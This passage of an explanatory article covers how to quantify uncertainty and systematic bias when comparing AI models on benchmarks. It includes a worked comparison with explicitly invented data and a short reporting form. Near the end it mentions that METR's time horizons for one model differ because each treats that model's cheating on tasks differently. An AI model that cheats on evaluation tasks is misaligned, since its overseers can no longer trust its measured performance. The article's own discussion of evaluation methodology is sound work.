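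Phillips and colleagues warn against adding a known bias in quadrature. When the bias is two standard errors, one common way of doing this gives nominal 95% intervals with nearly 100% coverage, and another gives less than 80%. *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects* (2019) traces the practice to the expected squared error. The combined value is a fair measure of the typical error, but multiplying it by a constant does not give an interval with known coverage.

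An interval can also be lopsided because the result does not change linearly with the parameter. In the earlier judge example, the corrected accuracy was 82.4% if the judge accepted 10% of wrong answers. It rises by 1.5 points if the judge accepts 2% of them and falls by 1.8 points if it accepts 18%. According to Barlow's *Asymmetric Systematic Errors* (2003), physicists traditionally add the upward and downward errors separately in quadrature. This preserves the lopsidedness however many errors they add, even though the sum of many independent errors tends to become symmetric. An evaluator can avoid the problem by repeatedly drawing random values for all the parameters and looking at the spread of the recalculated results.

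### A complete comparison of two models

All the data in this example are invented. A company wants to know whether model A or model B answers school science questions more accurately. It gives both models 2,000 public questions, and a language model judges the answers. A gets 1,520 right (76%) and B gets 1,440 (72%). Only A is right on 220 questions and only B on 140, so A's lead of 4.0 points has a standard error of 0.94 points and an ordinary 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.9 points.

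The evaluator assumes that the questions are a random sample of those the company cares about, the answer key is right, the judge treats both models alike, neither model saw the questions in training, and the wording favours neither. Before the run, the evaluator lists four departures from these assumptions and decides how to limit each. Model B's training ended before anyone published the questions, but 1,200 of them were already public when model A's training ended.

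| Departure | Source of the limit | Size that would erase the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Audit of 200 random questions | 40 keys that wrongly favour A |
| Judge favours A | Expert grading | The judge accepts one in seven of A's wrong answers and none of B's |
| A memorised questions | Test with altered questions | A memorised 24% of the 1,200 older questions |
| Wording favours one model | Pilot with unpublished questions | The wording favours A by 4 points |

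A smaller total bias of 2.4 points in A's favour would be enough to make the lead indistinguishable from chance.

#### The residual check

The evaluator estimates the questions' difficulties from 60 other models and tests two patterns chosen in advance, each at the 2.5% level. On the 700 questions that ask for a written explanation, A scores 22 points more than the fit predicts, a difference of 2.75 standard errors. This could mean that the judge is too lenient with A's explanations or that A explains things well.

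On the 1,200 older questions, A has six more points than predicted, with a standard error of 8.2. The difference is not significant, but if memorisation had raised A's score by one point, the check would have detected it only about 10% of the time.

#### The correction for the judge

Experts then grade both models' answers to 500 further questions without knowing which model wrote them. The judge wrongly accepted 12 of A's answers and wrongly rejected five. For B, it wrongly accepted seven and wrongly rejected five. It therefore overstated A's lead by five questions in 500, or 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.08. The corrected lead is 3.0 points, and its standard error is

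√(0.94² + 1.08²) = 1.43

#### The bound on memorisation

To estimate an upper bound on memorisation, the evaluator alters the figures in 300 of the older questions so that each has a different right answer. A model that has memorised the published answers should still give them sometimes. Model A never does, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on how often it would.

As a positive control, the evaluator trains a copy of A once on paraphrases of 100 newer questions. When the questions are altered, the copy still gives the old answer to 28 of them, and the lower confidence limit for this rate is about 20%. A has therefore memorised at most 1%/0.20 = 5% of the older questions, or 60. If these are no harder than the rest, A would have answered about 74% of them correctly anyway, so memorisation added at most 16 correct answers, or 0.8 points.

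#### The total

The audit found eight wrong answer keys among 200 questions, so up to 7.7% of all keys may be wrong. Both models lost the point on all eight, which suggests that wrong keys shrink A's lead rather than create it. In the pilot, rewording the questions changed the gap between the models by up to half a point.

| Departure | Possible shift in A's corrected lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | −0.25 to 0 |
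| Memorised questions | 0 to +0.8 |
| Wording | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| Linear total | −0.75 to +1.3 |

Without random error, the true lead would be between 1.7 and 3.75 points. The bias-aware interval, which adds the random error, runs from −0.7 to 6.1. If the evaluator instead assumes that the three shifts are independent and that every value in each range is equally likely, quadrature gives an interval from −0.2 to 5.6.

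The pilot used unpublished questions to avoid counting some of the memorisation twice. A model that has memorised a question may do better on its published wording, so a wording test on the benchmark would also have measured some of that advantage.

The evaluator could conclude: "A scored four points higher than B. Correcting for the judge reduces the lead to three points, and allowing for chance, wrong answer keys, memorisation and wording gives a range of −0.7 to 6.1 points. The results favour A but do not establish that it is more accurate."

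More than half of the variance comes from the 500 expert-graded questions, so a useful next step is to grade more. If the estimates stayed the same, grading 2,000 would narrow the interval to between −0.1 and 5.5. If averaging over several wordings also removed the wording range, the interval would narrow to between 0.4 and 5.1.

### A short reporting form

The form needs only one line per item. The right-hand column contains the entries for the invented comparison.

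| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Difference in accuracy on school science questions like these |
| Assumed model | Random sample of questions, correct keys, equal treatment by the judge, no memorisation, neutral wording |
| Corrections | −1.0 point for the judge, with a standard error of 1.08 |
| Ranges and their sources | Wrong keys −0.25 to 0 (audit), memorisation 0 to +0.8 (altered questions), wording ±0.5 (pilot). Methods fixed before the run |
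| Tipping point | Before correction, a bias of 2.4 points removes significance and 4.0 removes the lead |
| Checks and their power | Residuals of older questions: 10% power for a one-point inflation. Altered questions: 95% power if A memorised 5% and gives the old answer to a fifth of those |
| Departures left unbounded | Mistakes by the experts, memorised questions that are harder than average, real questions that differ from the benchmark |
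| Result | 3.0 points after correction, range −0.7 to 6.1 |

The last range combines statistical limits with a judgment that the pilot's result applies to this benchmark. NIST's guidelines on measurement uncertainty reserve the term "confidence interval" for cases where every component of the uncertainty is evaluated statistically, so "range" or "uncertainty interval" is the safer name here.

### What NIST asks for

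NIST's 2026 report on statistical models argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results and disclose its assumptions, and that they should define which accuracy they are measuring. The choice of accuracy can change a conclusion, because two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. These recommendations correspond to the first two lines of the form.

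The report demonstrates its approach by fitting generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These regressions can estimate the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong.

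The intervals in NIST's announcement allow for the choice of questions and for inconsistent answers to the same question. The announcement does not call for ranges for departures, tipping points or the power of checks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comment on a separate draft that covers the whole process from choosing benchmarks to reporting results. The form is compatible with both documents, so an evaluator could add its remaining lines to a report that follows them.

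### Common failures

#### Choosing ranges after seeing the result

In the invented comparison, the corrected lead of 3.0 points stays significant as long as the remaining bias is at most 0.55 points in either direction. An evaluator who knows this can easily find reasons to set the bias limit at 0.5 points. Unless the evaluator recorded the limit before the run, readers can't tell whether it was chosen to keep the lead significant.

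#### Ignoring the uncertainty of a correction

If the evaluator subtracts the judge's one-point bias but keeps the original standard error, the interval is 1.1 to 4.9 points, and A seems clearly better. If the evaluator also includes the correction's uncertainty, the interval is 0.2 to 5.8 points, before any allowance for the other departures. NIST's measurement guidelines assume that people correct every recognised effect that matters and then include the standard uncertainty of the correction in the total uncertainty.

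#### Misreading checks

A non-significant result does not prove that a departure is absent. The check on older questions, for example, had only 10% power. Barlow tells physicists to do nothing when a check passes, but his objection is to adding the small differences from passed checks to the systematic error, because the most careful analysts, who run the most checks, would then report the largest errors.

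Barlow's rule applies to checks for unsuspected mistakes. If such a check passes, it belongs in the report with its power but adds nothing to the total. The evaluator suspected memorisation from the start, so its effect needs a limit whether or not a test finds it.

Evaluators can also make a check too easy to pass by comparing the change in a result with the result's own standard error, because two analyses of mostly the same data should agree much more closely than that. Barlow shows that the standard error of the difference is √(σ₂² − σ₁²), where σ₁ is the standard error from all the data and σ₂ is the one from a subset. Leaving out a tenth of the questions should typically change A's uncorrected lead by 0.3 points. A change of 0.8 is smaller than the lead's standard error but still deserves an explanation.

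When a check fails, the analyst should look for the cause and add the discrepancy to the error only as a last resort. In Barlow's example, a physicist fits a straight line to a slightly curved relation between 0 and 1 and gets a slope of 1.3. Fitting each half separately gives 1.15 and 1.45. Adding ±0.15 to the slope is too cautious between 0 and 1, where the line fits well. If the line is extended to 5, the ±0.15 allows for an error of only 0.75, but the line is wrong by 6.

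#### Reporting only the variations that leave the conclusion intact

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much this could hide. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. A score above 50 means that GPT-4.1 mini beat o3-mini.

| Instructions | Setups | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons before the verdict | 4 | 53.0 to 53.9 |
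| Give only the verdict | 4 | 49.4 to 49.9 |

GPT-4.1 mini was ahead in each of the first four setups, and a report of only those four would look like a thorough robustness check. In the other four, the models were almost even, mainly because the judge gave many more ties.

Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternatives in advance and reporting all of them, along with an unchanged rerun of each. The reruns matter because repeating the default setup changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by only about one point. With label-only verdicts, reruns changed between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes, so each setup needs its own rerun.

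METR's March 2026 analysis of its time horizons is a good model of open reporting. Most of the variations METR published lowered its headline figure. METR also included a table of the main sources of uncertainty with the approximate size of each, and listed changes it had not tried, such as accounting for people's failed attempts at tasks.

### Averaging reasonable analyses or showing them all

An evaluator who reports the result of every variation must still decide whether to combine the results into one number. Social scientists have argued for years about this question in multiverse analysis, which repeats a study with every combination of reasonable choices. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, distinguish people who treat the estimates as meaningful on their own from people who interpret each estimate only together with the choices that produced it.

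A summary is useful because nobody can read thousands of results separately. But a simple average gives every analysis the same weight, however implausible. Okubo (2026) recounts in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* that the sociologist Adam Slez proposed in 2019 to weight analyses by how well they fit the data. Cristobal Young replied that this is just another way of selecting a model, because one model received 94% of the weight in Slez's own example. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes other compromises, such as discarding models that predict poorly or testing all the analyses jointly.

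Reporting every analysis can also mislead readers. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion analyses of topics in political science and concluded that many findings were fragile. Katrin Auspurg objected that most of the analyses were unjustified, and in one application only 1,152 of 92,160 met her criteria. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that what counts as justified is contested.

Linde and colleagues add that a plot of all the estimates creates an "illusion of probability". The analyst decides how many variants of each kind to run, so a value is not more likely to be true just because many analyses produce it. Counting significant results has a similar weakness. In an example on disability in later life, *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) found one effect significant in every analysis before correction for multiple testing and in none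 afterwards.

Okubo argues that participants in the dispute overlook whether the analyses estimate the same quantity. For the effect of union membership on wages, an analysis that adjusts for occupation may estimate a different effect from one that does not, because joining a union can change a person's occupation. In the pooled results, one estimate in five was negative. Okubo then grouped the analyses by their assumptions about cause and effect. In all six groups where adjustment could identify the effect, the estimate was positive and statistically significant. Grouping does not always strengthen the evidence for a claim, since the evidence that hurricanes with female names kill more people remained weak in every group.

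METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol measure different things because each scores the model's cheating differently. Their average would not estimate anything, so the evaluator should report them separately and state what each one measures.

METR's alternative curves for Claude Opus 4.6 all estimate the same horizon, so a weighted average of their estimates is defensible if the report also gives the range. Averaging is most defensible when the options are interchangeable, like Messing's judges and wordings, and the target quantity is itself an average over them.
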